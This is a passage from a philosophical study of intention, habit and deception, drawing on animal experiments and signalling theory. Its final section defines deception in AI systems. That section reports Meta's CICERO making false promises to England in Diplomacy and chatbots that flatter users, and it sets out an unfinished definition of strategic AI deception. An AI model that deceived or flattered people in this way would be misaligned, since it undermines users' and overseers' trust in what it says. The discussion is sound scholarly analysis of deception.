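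Pacherie describes an experiment by Yves Rossetti and colleagues in which the hand did something the person was trying not to do. People pointed at a green target that sometimes changed just as they began to move. They were to follow the target if it only jumped to a new place, but stop if it changed colour, whether or not it also jumped. When the target did both, people quickly redirected their hands to the new place instead of stopping, in a time window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds. The target's position was guiding the hand despite the instruction to stop.

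### Pacherie's three layers

Pacherie accounts for these results by distinguishing three layers of intention, which normally operate together:

- A *distal intention* settles what to do and prompts a plan for doing it. For example, someone may intend to eat the chocolate cake on her desk when she has finished writing.
- A *proximal intention* starts the action now and fits the plan to what the person perceives. She sees where the plate is and reaches for it.
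- A *motor intention* specifies the movement in detail, without her necessarily being aware of it. For example, people grip a cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it upside down.

Each layer of intention can cause the next, and the earlier layers remain active. While the motor intention adjusts the person's fingers, the distal intention still keeps the action in line with her reasons, so she might stop if she remembered that the cake was for somebody else.

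*Standing intentions*, which people keep over a long period, can explain some acts that people do without deciding to. A woman driving home changes gear without deciding to, but her intention to get home explains the gear change, provided she has that intention as she drives and would change direction if she gave it up. No such intention covers the idle movement of her tongue. A standing intention to let her body move freely would be too broad, because it would also cover her breathing.

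Pacherie can say more about the tongue, because her theory doesn't require all three layers of intention for an action. A routine action can start without a proximal intention, when the most strongly activated of several competing movements is carried out. If the person then notices what she is doing and decides to continue, a proximal intention begins to control the action too. Pacherie defines an action in the minimal sense as a bodily movement together with the motor intention that causes and guides it. An intentional action also needs a proximal intention. On this view, the reader's tongue-moving could be an action without being an intentional one.

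### Whether a motor intention is an intention

Pacherie admits that motor intentions lack some usual features of intentions. Their content is not the kind that a sentence expresses, and people may be unaware of them. She still counts them as intentions because they represent goals and the means to them, they succeed when the world comes to match them, and they cause what they represent.

Shea's toy machine comes close to meeting these conditions, since its target represents a place and helps bring the machine there. The subtraction that sets its speed and direction is also something like specifying a means. A human motor intention is far more elaborate, because it accounts for the joints' limits and what the person will do next with the object. But that makes it a more detailed goal representation, not obviously an intention.

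Bratman's test shows that a motor intention is not an ordinary intention. In Rossetti's experiment, a person could have a proximal intention to stop and, for a fraction of a second, a motor intention to reach the target's new place. If both were ordinary intentions, she would be irrational to have them together, as Bratman's player would be if he intended to hit both targets. But it would be absurd to call her irrational because her hand moved before she could stop it.

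Some philosophers also distinguish intentions from other representations that guide action. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of what Pacherie calls motor intentions don't meet the constraints on intentions, and reserves the name for those that do. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, think that motor representations help to explain why an action is purposive but are not a variety of intention. Shea describes similar states without calling them intentions. He says that unconscious representations help us adjust our steps to avoid bumping into people on a busy street.

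One can defend the claim that every action needs an intention by counting motor representations as intentions, but this makes the claim much weaker. Idly moving one's tongue is a good counterexample if an intention has to settle what to do and fit with the person's other plans. It may not be one if a motor representation is enough, but a function theorist can accept that weaker claim too. Motor representations plausibly exist because they have helped people and animals move successfully, which is how function-based accounts explain what such states represent.

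The weaker claim still requires something to be present when the agent acts, but a motor representation may specify only the movement, not its purpose. A dog that barks out of habit at a closed door could have a motor representation of barking, which on Pacherie's definition might make the barking its action. That representation need not include the door opening. If the dog barks in order to get out, the purpose must come from something else, such as earlier occasions when barking worked.

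## Habits and goal-directed actions in experiments

A dog that barks at the back door out of habit sounds just like one that barks because it wants to go into the garden. We could tell them apart by making the garden less appealing to the dog. Suppose the owner carries the dog out through the front door one afternoon, and a sprinkler soaks it in the garden. If the dog has been barking to reach the garden, it should bark less that evening. If it barks out of habit, it should bark as before, since nothing unpleasant has ever followed its barking.

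Psychologists have run experiments on habits and goal-directed actions in rats for more than forty years, and more recently in people. Behaviour is under *goal-directed control* if it depends on the current value of its outcome, and under *habitual control* if a cue triggers it regardless of that value.

### The outcome-devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson introduced the standard test in 1981. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, it has three stages:

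1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive. They either let the rats eat their fill or give them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating.
3. The rats go back to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

A rat has a reason to press less at the third stage only if it knows that pressing brings pellets and takes into account how much it values pellets now. If it presses as much as before, past rewards seem to be driving its behaviour.

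The experimenters withhold the pellets so that the rat can't learn anything new about pressing. In *Stimulus control of habits*, some rats had become ill after eating sugar pellets and would hardly touch them, but they still pressed as often as healthy rats when no pellets came. They also chose whichever lever the current signal called for, so they were not pressing at random. Once pressing delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the healthy rats. If pressing had delivered pellets from the start of the test, the rats' habit would have looked like goal-directed behaviour.

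In the 1981 experiments, rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and got another kind free. Some then became ill after eating the earned kind and others after eating the free kind. The rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than the others. Since both groups had been ill, illness alone could not explain the difference.

Adams reported in 1982 that longer training could remove this effect. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less when the food lost its value, but rats that had made 500 did not. The natural interpretation is that pressing begins as a way of getting food and becomes a habit with repetition.

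However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies behaviour never became habitual, even after extensive training. De Wit and colleagues report that rats with a choice between two responses remain goal-directed. The rule for delivering food also matters. On a *ratio* schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an *interval* schedule, food becomes available after a certain time, and extra presses gain little. Interval schedules make rats less sensitive to devaluation. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training on ratio schedules.

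### Looking for the same change in people

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the change from goal-directed action to habit in people, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract picture. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

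De Wit and colleagues then tried to produce habits in five experiments. The last two closely copied the 2009 study, but without the scanner.

| Experiment | People | Task | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press pedals to avoid mild shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | 72 | Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | 43 | Press keys to earn coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal, in the same people |
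| 3A | 64 | Press keys for M&Ms or corn chips | 1 or 3 days |
| 3B | 51 | Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 1 or 3 days |

None of the experiments showed habits growing with training. In the first, after the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, people's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by an average of 74 per cent, and their responses to the other signal by 2 per cent. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials differed slightly from people with 4, but people with 96 did not, which is not what we would expect if a habit were strengthening. In experiment 3A, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet both cut back on the unwanted snack by a similar amount.

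These results don't show that people lack habits. People in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes that had lost their value, and longer training might have produced more. The noisy scanner may also have made people in the original 2009 study rely more on habit. But experiments 3A and 3B together tested 115 people, compared with 31 in the original study, so the original result now looks doubtful.

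Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty later joined a larger test across several laboratories, which Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) reported in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. According to Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) in *The evaluation of devaluation*, the planned analyses again showed no effect of training. An unplanned analysis suggested that most people in both groups had not adjusted to the devaluation at all. Pool and colleagues proposed that one day was enough to form a habit, so two more days could do little to strengthen it. Gera and colleagues repeated the study in a scanner in 2023 and reached a similar conclusion.

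Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test and might have been saving it for later. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with money instead, in which 107 students pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay. The experimenters then announced that one of the two would now reduce their pay. Students who had trained for three days were no more habitual than those who had trained for one. Of the three-day group, 40 of 52 clearly adjusted to the change, compared with 31 of 55 in the one-day group. This is hard to explain if one day of training had already made most people's pressing habitual.

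The less students disliked the devalued picture, the less they changed their pressing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the two snack studies. But the correlations were weak, at 0.32 in their own data and 0.20 and 0.28 in the snack studies, so lingering desire may explain some, but not all, of the apparent habits. It is still a serious problem for the test, because a person who keeps pressing may be pursuing a goal the experimenters failed to remove.

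### Habits that show only when people hurry

Another possibility is that people form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four responses went with each of four signals. They practised in a single session or over four days, then had to swap two of the responses. People who had practised longer gave the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found a similar effect when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were biased towards the old set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone after two and a half to three seconds.

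This is better evidence that practice strengthens the link between a cue and a response. But changing which key is correct is different from changing what a result is worth. A person who presses the old key in a hurry may have done so by mistake, while still wanting the same result as before. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared the two kinds of test and found that their results diverged, so we can't assume they measure the same thing.

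In a third kind of test, the reward now comes only if the person refrains from pressing, so someone who presses out of habit misses the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used this test in three experiments, reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, and found no sign that three days of training had produced a habit.

Laboratory training may be too short to form habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a task that does produce habits through longer training. It argues that earlier experiments limited practice to a few sessions in an unfamiliar place, whereas everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar surroundings.

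The evidence for habitual control is much stronger in rats than in people. Rats can keep working for food they no longer want, depending on how they were trained. A few days of laboratory practice does not reliably have the same effect in people.

### Stored values and searching a model

Computer scientists distinguish two ways of choosing actions, which together would explain both results of the devaluation test. Dung connects them with goal-directed and habitual control in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. A *model-based* system represents what each action leads to and, separately, what each outcome is worth, and combines the two when it chooses. A *model-free* system stores a value for each action in each situation, based on how well that action has turned out before, but does not represent the outcome that made the action valuable.

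Suppose that pressing a lever delivers a pellet nine times in ten, that a pellet is worth 1, and that doing nothing is worth 0. A model-based rat would calculate:

value of pressing = chance of a pellet × present value of a pellet = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

After enough training, a model-free rat would have a stored value of about 0.9 for pressing, so both rats would press. Now suppose the pellets make the rats ill, so a pellet is worth −1. The model-based rat now calculates the value of pressing as 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which is worse than doing nothing, so it stops. The model-free rat still has its stored value of 0.9, because it has not pressed the lever since the pellets' value changed.

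If pressing now brings nothing, the stored value will fall gradually towards 0, so at first this rat will press about as much as a healthy one. If pressing brings the bad pellets, the value will fall below 0 and the rat will stop. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* behaved this way.

Looking up a stored value is faster than searching a model, but searching uses up-to-date information. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a computational model of this trade-off and tests it on a simulated devaluation experiment, in which the food's value falls from 1 to −1 after the poisoning. The trade-off would also explain why people's habits show mainly when they hurry.

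The claim that habits in living creatures are stored values is less certain. On the older view, which goes back to Edward Thorndike, reward strengthens a connection between a cue and a response, and the animal need not store a value. De Wit and colleagues also report a difficulty from a task in which people make two choices in a row. Option A usually leads to one place and option B to another, but occasionally they swap. Sometimes a person chooses A, ends up where B usually leads, and wins a reward there. A model-free learner will then tend to choose A again, because A was just followed by a reward, whereas a model-based learner will switch to B, because B is the better way back to the reward.

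People who made more model-based choices in this task also adjusted more to devaluation. If model-free learning produced habits, people who made more model-free choices should have adjusted less, but they did not. The theory's claim about model-based learning therefore has better support than its claim about model-free learning.

Reinforcement explains the origin of both habitual and goal-directed behaviour, because both are learned. The same rewarded lever presses that could give a rat a stored value for pressing could also teach it that pressing brings pellets.

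### The same function under different control

On Shea's account, getting pellets is a stabilised function of pressing for both rats. This does not imply that one rat will stop pressing when the pellets make it ill and the other will carry on.

Rats on ratio schedules can stay goal-directed through long training, so a function theorist cannot distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by the length of training or the number of rewards alone. Training affects later behaviour only through what it leaves in the rat. The test is therefore whether the rat now represents the food in a way that lets the food's current value affect its lever pressing.

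This is a limit of the idea of function, but it does not refute function-based accounts. Shea's theory already allows some systems to have a separate state that specifies a goal and others to work without one. Experimenters can use the devaluation test to look for such a difference in a system's behaviour.

The two kinds of account disagree about the rat that keeps pressing the lever even though the pellets would make it sick. On a function-based account, it is still pressing in order to get pellets. On an intention-based account, getting pellets can't be its purpose if it no longer wants them. Most of us would probably hesitate to say that this rat is *trying* to get pellets. A function theorist can accept that by distinguishing the function of the pressing from the rat's own aim, as with the kimu.

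The rat that stops comes much closer to having an intention. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe explanations of a rat's lever-pulling that appeal to belief-like states about what is likely and desire-like states about what is valuable. These resemble the belief and pro attitude in Davidson's early theory. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* goes further and calls goal-directed action intentional, but only in Brentano's sense of being about something.

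An animal can represent an outcome while choosing without intending it. Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar water, and compares the two before pressing the lever. It has represented both outcomes, but it can't have intended both. An intention to get pellets would be a further state that settled the choice and guided what the rat did next. The rat may have such a state, or the comparison may trigger the press directly. The devaluation test can't distinguish these possibilities, because the rat would stop pressing in either case once the pellets were devalued.

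Philosophers also disagree about whether goal-directed control is enough for acting on reasons. As Dung reports, Butlin argues that it is, because a model-based learner represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them. Dung replies that this describes only goal-directed control. If that were enough for acting on reasons, calculations in a person's motor system, which the person can't reflect on or experience, might count too. Dung suggests that an agent may need to recognise its reasons *as* reasons and be able to endorse or reject them. That seems too demanding as a test for intention, since a small child can reach for a biscuit on purpose without assessing her reasons. But Dung is right that using an outcome's value in a calculation doesn't by itself make that value the agent's reason.

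### Whether a habitual act is done for a reason

*The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes* uses habits, which people carry out without considering the outcome, to challenge the view that every action is caused by an intention. If habitual processes sometimes control what we do, they can make us act against everything we currently intend. For example, someone who is full of chocolate drink and would now prefer peppermint tea may still go for the chocolate. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

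One reply is that an intention can work through a habit. Someone decides to get fit and exercises whenever her alarm rings, until she no longer has to think about it. Felletti similarly holds that intentions do not cause habitual acts, but that the acts stay connected to the goals behind the habit. However, *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes* points out that many habits never had such a goal. A person may eat chocolate after dinner as a rare treat and end up with a habit she never wanted. Even a habit that began with a good intention can outlast it. The woman who took up exercise might now want above all to let a new partner sleep, and be dismayed to find herself exercising when her alarm rings.

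Bill Pollard's *Habits in action* rejects the assumption that rational action must be done for a reason. Pollard describes a habitual action as one that a person has repeated, does without deliberating or trying, and still controls. He thinks Davidson's theory distorts other kinds of rational action by treating deliberate action as the model for them all. If Pollard is right, we can explain why a woman locks her door at night by citing her habit, without also attributing a suitable belief and desire to her each time. Locking the door is still her action, and it can still be sensible.

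Critics object that Pollard treats habit and skill alike. Fluent piano playing and nail-biting are both automatic, but a pianist's training has made her better at achieving a result she wants. Pollard also thinks repetition gives a habit a purpose of its own, which critics find unexplained. A function-based account could explain this, at least for habits that persist because of their results. But that would explain what the habit is for, and the woman at the door might not have that purpose in mind.

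Kalis and Ometto defend a view closer to Anscombe's in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (2021). On their account, an action is intentional partly because it makes sense, from the agent's own point of view, as something she is doing. This could cover many habits without requiring a separate intention to cause them. The woman locking her door could say straight away that she was locking up for the night. The woman exercising against her will could also say what she was doing, but exercising would not make sense to her as something to do that morning.

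The devaluation test suggests also asking, in such cases, whether the person would carry on if the result no longer mattered. For example, a man who turns left towards his office every weekday might do the same on a public holiday when he is going to the shops, then notice a moment later and turn round. Getting to work was not his reason for turning left that day. It may not be what triggers the turn on workdays either, but it is still his reason for not turning round on those days.

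## Deception with and without an intention to mislead

Deceiving someone seems to mean trying to make them believe something false, so it looks like one of the acts that most need an intention. A man can turn left towards his office out of habit, without intending to go there, but it is harder to see how he could deceive someone out of habit. Yet biologists describe fireflies and snakes as deceptive, and some researchers say the same of computer programs. If they are right, deception does not need an intention.

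On the standard view in philosophy, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) puts it, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. This does not require speech, since a footballer can deceive a defender by leaning one way and running the other. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* quotes a fuller definition from James Mahon, which also requires the deceiver to know or believe that the belief is false.

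Mahon's addition excludes honest mistakes. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) imagines someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells another person so. The speaker intends the other person to believe this, and it is false, but the speaker is only trying to inform. Krstić calls this misleading by *mistake*. If someone means to text a smiling face but slips and sends a sad one, that is misleading by *accident*. Neither case is deception, although both leave someone with a false belief.

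### The firefly

Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly over meadows looking for a mate. When a *Photinus* female on the ground replies with the right flashes, the male flies down and they mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes reply with the same flashes and eat the male when he arrives.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use the firefly to present a dilemma for definitions of deception. A definition that leaves out intentions needs some other way to distinguish deception from error. One that requires them excludes the *Photuris* female, who surely has no intention of giving males false beliefs. Most writers on human deception accept this exclusion. They can say that biologists use the word in a different sense, as physicists do with "work".

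Artiga and Paternotte want one definition of deception that covers cases with and without an intention to mislead. They point out that biologists already rely on intuitions about human deceit when deciding which animals deceive, and that some animals are hard to classify. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If deception required an intention, we would have to find out what Yeroen intended before we could say that he was deceiving Nikkie. That would be inconvenient, but it doesn't show that his intention is irrelevant. The case for a single definition depends mostly on whether anyone can produce one that works.

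### Signals that mislead and pay

Biologists usually replace the deceiver's intention with benefits and harms. Brian Skyrms gave an influential version in 2010. As Artiga and Paternotte set it out, the use of a signal *m* is deceptive if and only if:

1. *m* carries misinformation;
2. senders systematically benefit from sending signals of this type; and
3. receivers systematically lose by it.

Skyrms measures the information that *m* carries about a state of the world *q* by how much the signal changes the probability of *q*:

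I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*)]

P(*q*) is the probability of *q* without the signal *m*, and P(*q* | *m*) is its probability given the signal. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another state.

Suppose the probability that a *Photinus* female is waiting at a certain spot is 0.2, and that it rises to 0.8 when a reply comes from there. This time a *Photuris* female sent the reply. The false state, that a *Photinus* female is there, has gained log₂(0.8/0.2) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The true state, that none is there, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, which gives log₂(0.2/0.8) = −2 bits. A reply from a real *Photinus* female would change the probabilities in the same way, but the state that gained 2 bits would then be true.

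To assess benefit and harm, Skyrms compares what happened with what would have happened if the male firefly had responded in the best way to his real situation. The male would have stayed away and lived, and the predator would have gone hungry. Skyrms needs the conditions of benefit and harm to exclude errors. A firefly that flashed wrongly because of a defect might also raise the probability of something false, but senders would not systematically gain from such defects. If senders do systematically gain from a misleading signal, natural selection or a similar process probably keeps them sending it, so the receivers' mistakes are not accidental.

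Jonathan Birch makes this history part of the definition. On his 2019 account, as Krstić reports it, a signal S that an organism sends in a state of the world X is deceptive if and only if:

- (a) sending S in X elicits some behaviour B in the receiver;
- (b) what explains this response is not any benefit that B brings the receiver in X, but the fact that B pays off for receivers in a different state, X′, which S makes more probable, so that P(X′ | S) > P(X′);
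- (c) the sender sends S in X as part of a strategy; and
- (d) selection has maintained this strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that result when receivers do B in X.

A strategy is a pattern of behaviour that one generation can pass on to the next, of the form "in context C, do this". In the firefly example, X is the presence of a predator, X′ is the presence of a willing mate, and B is flying down. Birch assesses the probabilities from the receiver's standpoint and doesn't require the sender to benefit.

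Artiga and Paternotte also reject the requirement that the deceiver benefits. In a study by Erat and Gneezy, a fair number of participants were willing to tell a lie that hurt them a little and greatly helped the person they lied to. Deception need not involve a signal either, since a stick insect deceives predators by looking like a twig. It also need not do much harm, because a predator with plenty of other prey hardly suffers from missing one insect.

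The human lies are good counterexamples to any general definition of deception that requires a benefit to the deceiver. The case against this requirement is weaker in biology, because Artiga and Paternotte found no real animals whose deception harms the deceiver. They rely on imaginary ones, such as monkeys that warn their relatives of a new predator by giving the alarm call for a different predator.

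### A function of misleading

Artiga and Paternotte put functions in place of both intentions and benefits. On their definition, M is a deceptive state if and only if:

1. M has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing someone from acquiring a particular piece of information; and
2. M leads to a misinformative state.

M can be a signal, a colour or a shape. Its function depends on its history, so the *Photuris* reply has the function of misleading because earlier replies of this kind brought food by misleading males.

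The definition also distinguishes deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give predator alarms when there is no predator, which distracts dominant animals and leaves more food for the caller. A capuchin that mistakes something harmless for a predator also gives a false alarm. Artiga and Paternotte say that this honest false alarm doesn't have the function of misleading, because such calls exist only because they have often been accurate. But the two calls may sound the same, so to classify them differently we have to sort calls by the circumstances in which monkeys give them, and ask what has kept monkeys calling when a rival is near food.

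A lie gets its function from the liar's intention. Artiga and Paternotte therefore treat intentions as one source of functions, much as Millikan does. A critic could say that their definition has two parts, "selected for misleading" and "intended to mislead", joined only by the word "function". The strength of this objection depends on whether Millikan is right that intentions and adaptations have functions in the same sense.

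Artiga and Paternotte say that if a mutation suddenly made some animals misuse a signal, this would at first be more like a collective error than deception, because its effects would not explain why the misuse exists. On this view, whether an animal deceives depends partly on history, so the first *Photuris* female to give the *Photinus* reply did not deceive the male she ate, although her descendants deceive males by doing the same thing. The swamp dog's first bark raised the same difficulty. An intention-based account does not handle the firefly case any better, though, because it implies that none of these fireflies deceive.

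### Deceptive without being deceitful

Krstić extends the functional account to people who mislead others without intending to. In his definition, M is a behaviour or trait, C is a context, and F is some further result. There is deception when:

1. F is the result of M in C;
2. in C, misleading is what generates F;
3. the function of M in C is to mislead; and
4. partly because of (3), M causally contributes to misleading.

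The Western hog-nosed snake, for example, turns on its back and plays dead when a predator threatens it. Playing dead is M, the presence of predators is C, and driving them off is F. Krstić regards conditions 3 and 4 as necessary and jointly sufficient for deception. The other two conditions explain why the snake has this behaviour. The snake also deceives when it fools an animal that was never going to eat it.

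He takes his notion of function from Garson and counts only a thing's nearest selected effect as its function. On this usage, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a further result. Likewise, the function of the firefly's reply is to mislead the male, and the meal is a further result. The rule needs some care, because light has to reach the male's eyes before the reply can mislead him, so misleading him is not literally the nearest effect.

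He uses the distinction between function and result to separate two ways of deceiving. An agent is *deceptive* in doing something if the function of the act in that context is to mislead, and *deceitful* if the agent intends to mislead by doing it. A swindler who invents a dead uncle in Nigeria to get ten dollars is both. The *Photuris* female is deceptive but not deceitful. She replies because doing so tends to bring food, and she need not register why it does.

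### Large pupils, make-up and job interviews

Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, thinks that people, like the firefly, often deceive without intending to. In Renaissance Venice, some women used extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to dilate their pupils, because people found large, lustrous eyes beautiful. Krstić cites modern research showing that people's pupils dilate most when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating. He concludes that the women looked attractive because their pupils gave a false impression of arousal. The women intended to look attractive, but they could not have known about this effect, so they did not intend to mislead. Krstić therefore counts them as deceptive but not deceitful.

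The example depends on observers having a false impression. Perhaps people like large pupils because, over evolutionary time, this taste led them to willing partners. On Neander's theory, Pietroski's kimu climb towards red without representing the absence of snorf, and an observer could likewise have the taste without representing anything about arousal. The belladonna would then please observers without misleading them. On Millikan's theory, the observer's response might represent a willing partner, and then Krstić's verdict would stand.

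A middle-aged television host puts on make-up to look younger and well rested, and thinks of it only as something his profession demands. The function of the make-up is to give viewers false beliefs about his age, but he may never have thought of it that way. This is a weaker example of deception without an intention to mislead than belladonna, because wanting to look younger to viewers is very close to wanting them to believe he is younger, and it takes little reflection to see the connection. Also, viewers who allow for make-up may not form a false belief.

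The last case is a candidate for an academic job who follows the common advice not to be himself at interviews. He acts like a calm, confident professional, although he has lost faith in his research and badly needs the work. He is thinking only of getting the job, but the act gets it for him by misleading the committee. Krstić attributes this function to the pressure on candidates, citing a figure of 3.5 per cent for the share of people with doctorates who secure an academic position. Krstić argues that even if everybody knows an interview is a performance, the performance is supposed to be evidence of real qualities, whereas nobody thinks that an actor who plays a killer would make a good one.

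A critic could also say that the candidate does intend to mislead, but *obliquely*. A man who bombs a bus to kill his wife knows that the other passengers will die, and accepts it. He intends their deaths obliquely, and we hold him responsible for them. Similarly, the candidate may know that the committee will get the wrong idea of him, and accept that in order to get the job. A defender of Krstić can reply that people can't accept a consequence they haven't noticed, and some candidates haven't noticed this one.

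The critic could go further in the case of the job candidate. Misleading the committee is how his plan works, not a side effect like the deaths of the passengers. If he understands this, he intends to mislead in the ordinary sense and is deceitful. The objection fails only for a candidate who doesn't understand why the act works, and there may not be many of those. The reply is much better for the women of Venice, since nobody at the time could have told them how belladonna worked. The argument therefore depends largely on one example, which relies on the doubtful premise about what observers represent.

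Krstić also considers the objection that his argument is circular because he uses these cases to support his definition, and then uses the definition to show that they are cases of deception. He answers that they also count as deception under Skyrms's and Birch's definitions, and that each has an analogue among animals. Some monarch butterflies lack the poison that protects other monarchs but look just like them, as the weak candidate looks like the strong one. Some animals have markings that make their horns look bigger, as make-up exaggerates a person's looks.

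This shows that the verdicts don't depend on Krstić's own definition. It will not persuade someone who holds the traditional view, because Skyrms and Birch also designed their definitions to apply without intentions. Independent support would have to come from how we react to such people, but feeling tricked is not a reliable sign of deception. We may feel tricked on learning that someone's youthful looks are make-up, even if they meant no harm, and we can also feel tricked by an honest mistake.

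### What the victim gets wrong

All the functional definitions need an account of being misled. Birch, and also Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, objected that Artiga and Paternotte had left "misinformative state" unexplained and that the obvious explanations fail. If the term means a false belief, nobody can deceive an insect, assuming insects have no beliefs. If it means a state in which the probabilities have moved the wrong way, as in Skyrms's definition, too many things count as deceptive.

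Monarch and viceroy butterflies show why. They look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one learns to avoid both. Suppose the probability that a viceroy is on a given flower is 0.1, and rises to 0.5 when the bird sees the shared pattern there. If the butterfly is a monarch, the pattern has given the false state, that a viceroy is there, log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits. That is more than the firefly's reply gave its false state, yet the monarch hasn't deceived the bird, only left it unsure which unpleasant butterfly is there.

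In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) answer that the victim must misrepresent something. On their revised definition, X is a deceptive state if and only if X has the function of causing a false representational state in the receiver by being a partial copy of a model. The *Photuris* reply partially copies the *Photinus* reply and has the function of producing the same state in the male when that state is false. The monarch's pattern doesn't have the function of making birds represent anything false. Artiga and Paternotte also drop the clause about preventing someone from acquiring information, because hiding the truth is not the same as deceiving. A well-camouflaged moth deceives a bird if the bird represents that there is no prey around, but not if the bird just fails to notice the moth.

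This deals with the butterflies, but the definition now needs a theory of what the receiver represents. Papineau's recipe correctly counts the male firefly as deceived. Flying down has the function of getting him a mate, and it achieves this only if a *Photinus* female is there, so his state represents that one is there. On a theory like Neander's, his state might represent only a flash of the right colour and timing. There was such a flash, so he would have made no error and the predator would not have deceived him. How we settle the old disagreement about what frogs represent therefore affects whether we count fireflies as deceivers.

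The requirement of a model is also less strict than it sounds. Artiga and Paternotte allow a model that has never existed, because some caterpillars resemble a snake without resembling any particular species. A new lie can then copy what an honest speaker would have said. People can also deceive by telling the truth to someone who distrusts them. If I warn you that a road is dangerous because I know you will conclude that it is safe, my true warning presumably has to copy a lie. If models can be this flexible, requiring mimicry excludes very little, and whether an act counts as deception depends mostly on the false representation.

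### Definitions for artificial systems

Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, defined deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition did not require a system to have intentions, beliefs or goals, and it did not rely on a theory of function. To exclude accidents, they looked for regular patterns of behaviour that could be explained by an outcome the system promoted, often because of its training.

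Their main example was CICERO, Meta's program for playing *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and conquest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The definition also covered chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks, and language models that repeat common misconceptions they learned from human writing, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

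These cases have little in common beyond their effect on people. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system produced a falsehood. A model may repeat a misconception because its training made those words likely, which is very different from choosing a falsehood because it expects the falsehood to mislead people. Function-based accounts add a possibility between these two, in which the falsehood persists because it misled people in the past, though the system doesn't expect it to have any effect.

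Some researchers use "functional" in another sense. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, base their definition on animal signalling and set intention aside. On their account a signal is deceptive if:

- the receiver's response brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
- the response is rational given what the receiver believes; and
- the receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

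These conditions do not require that the signal persists because it misled anyone, so they do not describe a function in the historical sense. The last condition also assumes that the sender has beliefs, and people dispute whether machines do.

Thormann proposes something closer to the traditional definition, using simpler counterparts of belief and desire, which he calls *g-beliefs* and *g-desires* ("g" for generalised). A system has them if it has states of two kinds that meet these conditions:

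- A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire that *q* together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is the case.
- The system can change either state while keeping the other, and sufficiently different states have the function of causing different behaviour.

Even a thermostat qualifies, because its temperature reading and its target can vary separately. If it reads 17 degrees and the target is 20, it turns the heating on. If the reading rises to 21, or the target drops to 15, it turns the heating off. A fixed response such as the beaver's tail splash doesn't qualify, because its description of danger and its direction to dive can't vary separately.

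A system E then *strategically deceives* another agent A if and only if:

1. E's behaviour causes A to g-believe something false, *p*, or prevents A from coming to g-believe that *p* is false;
2. E g-believes that *p* is false; and
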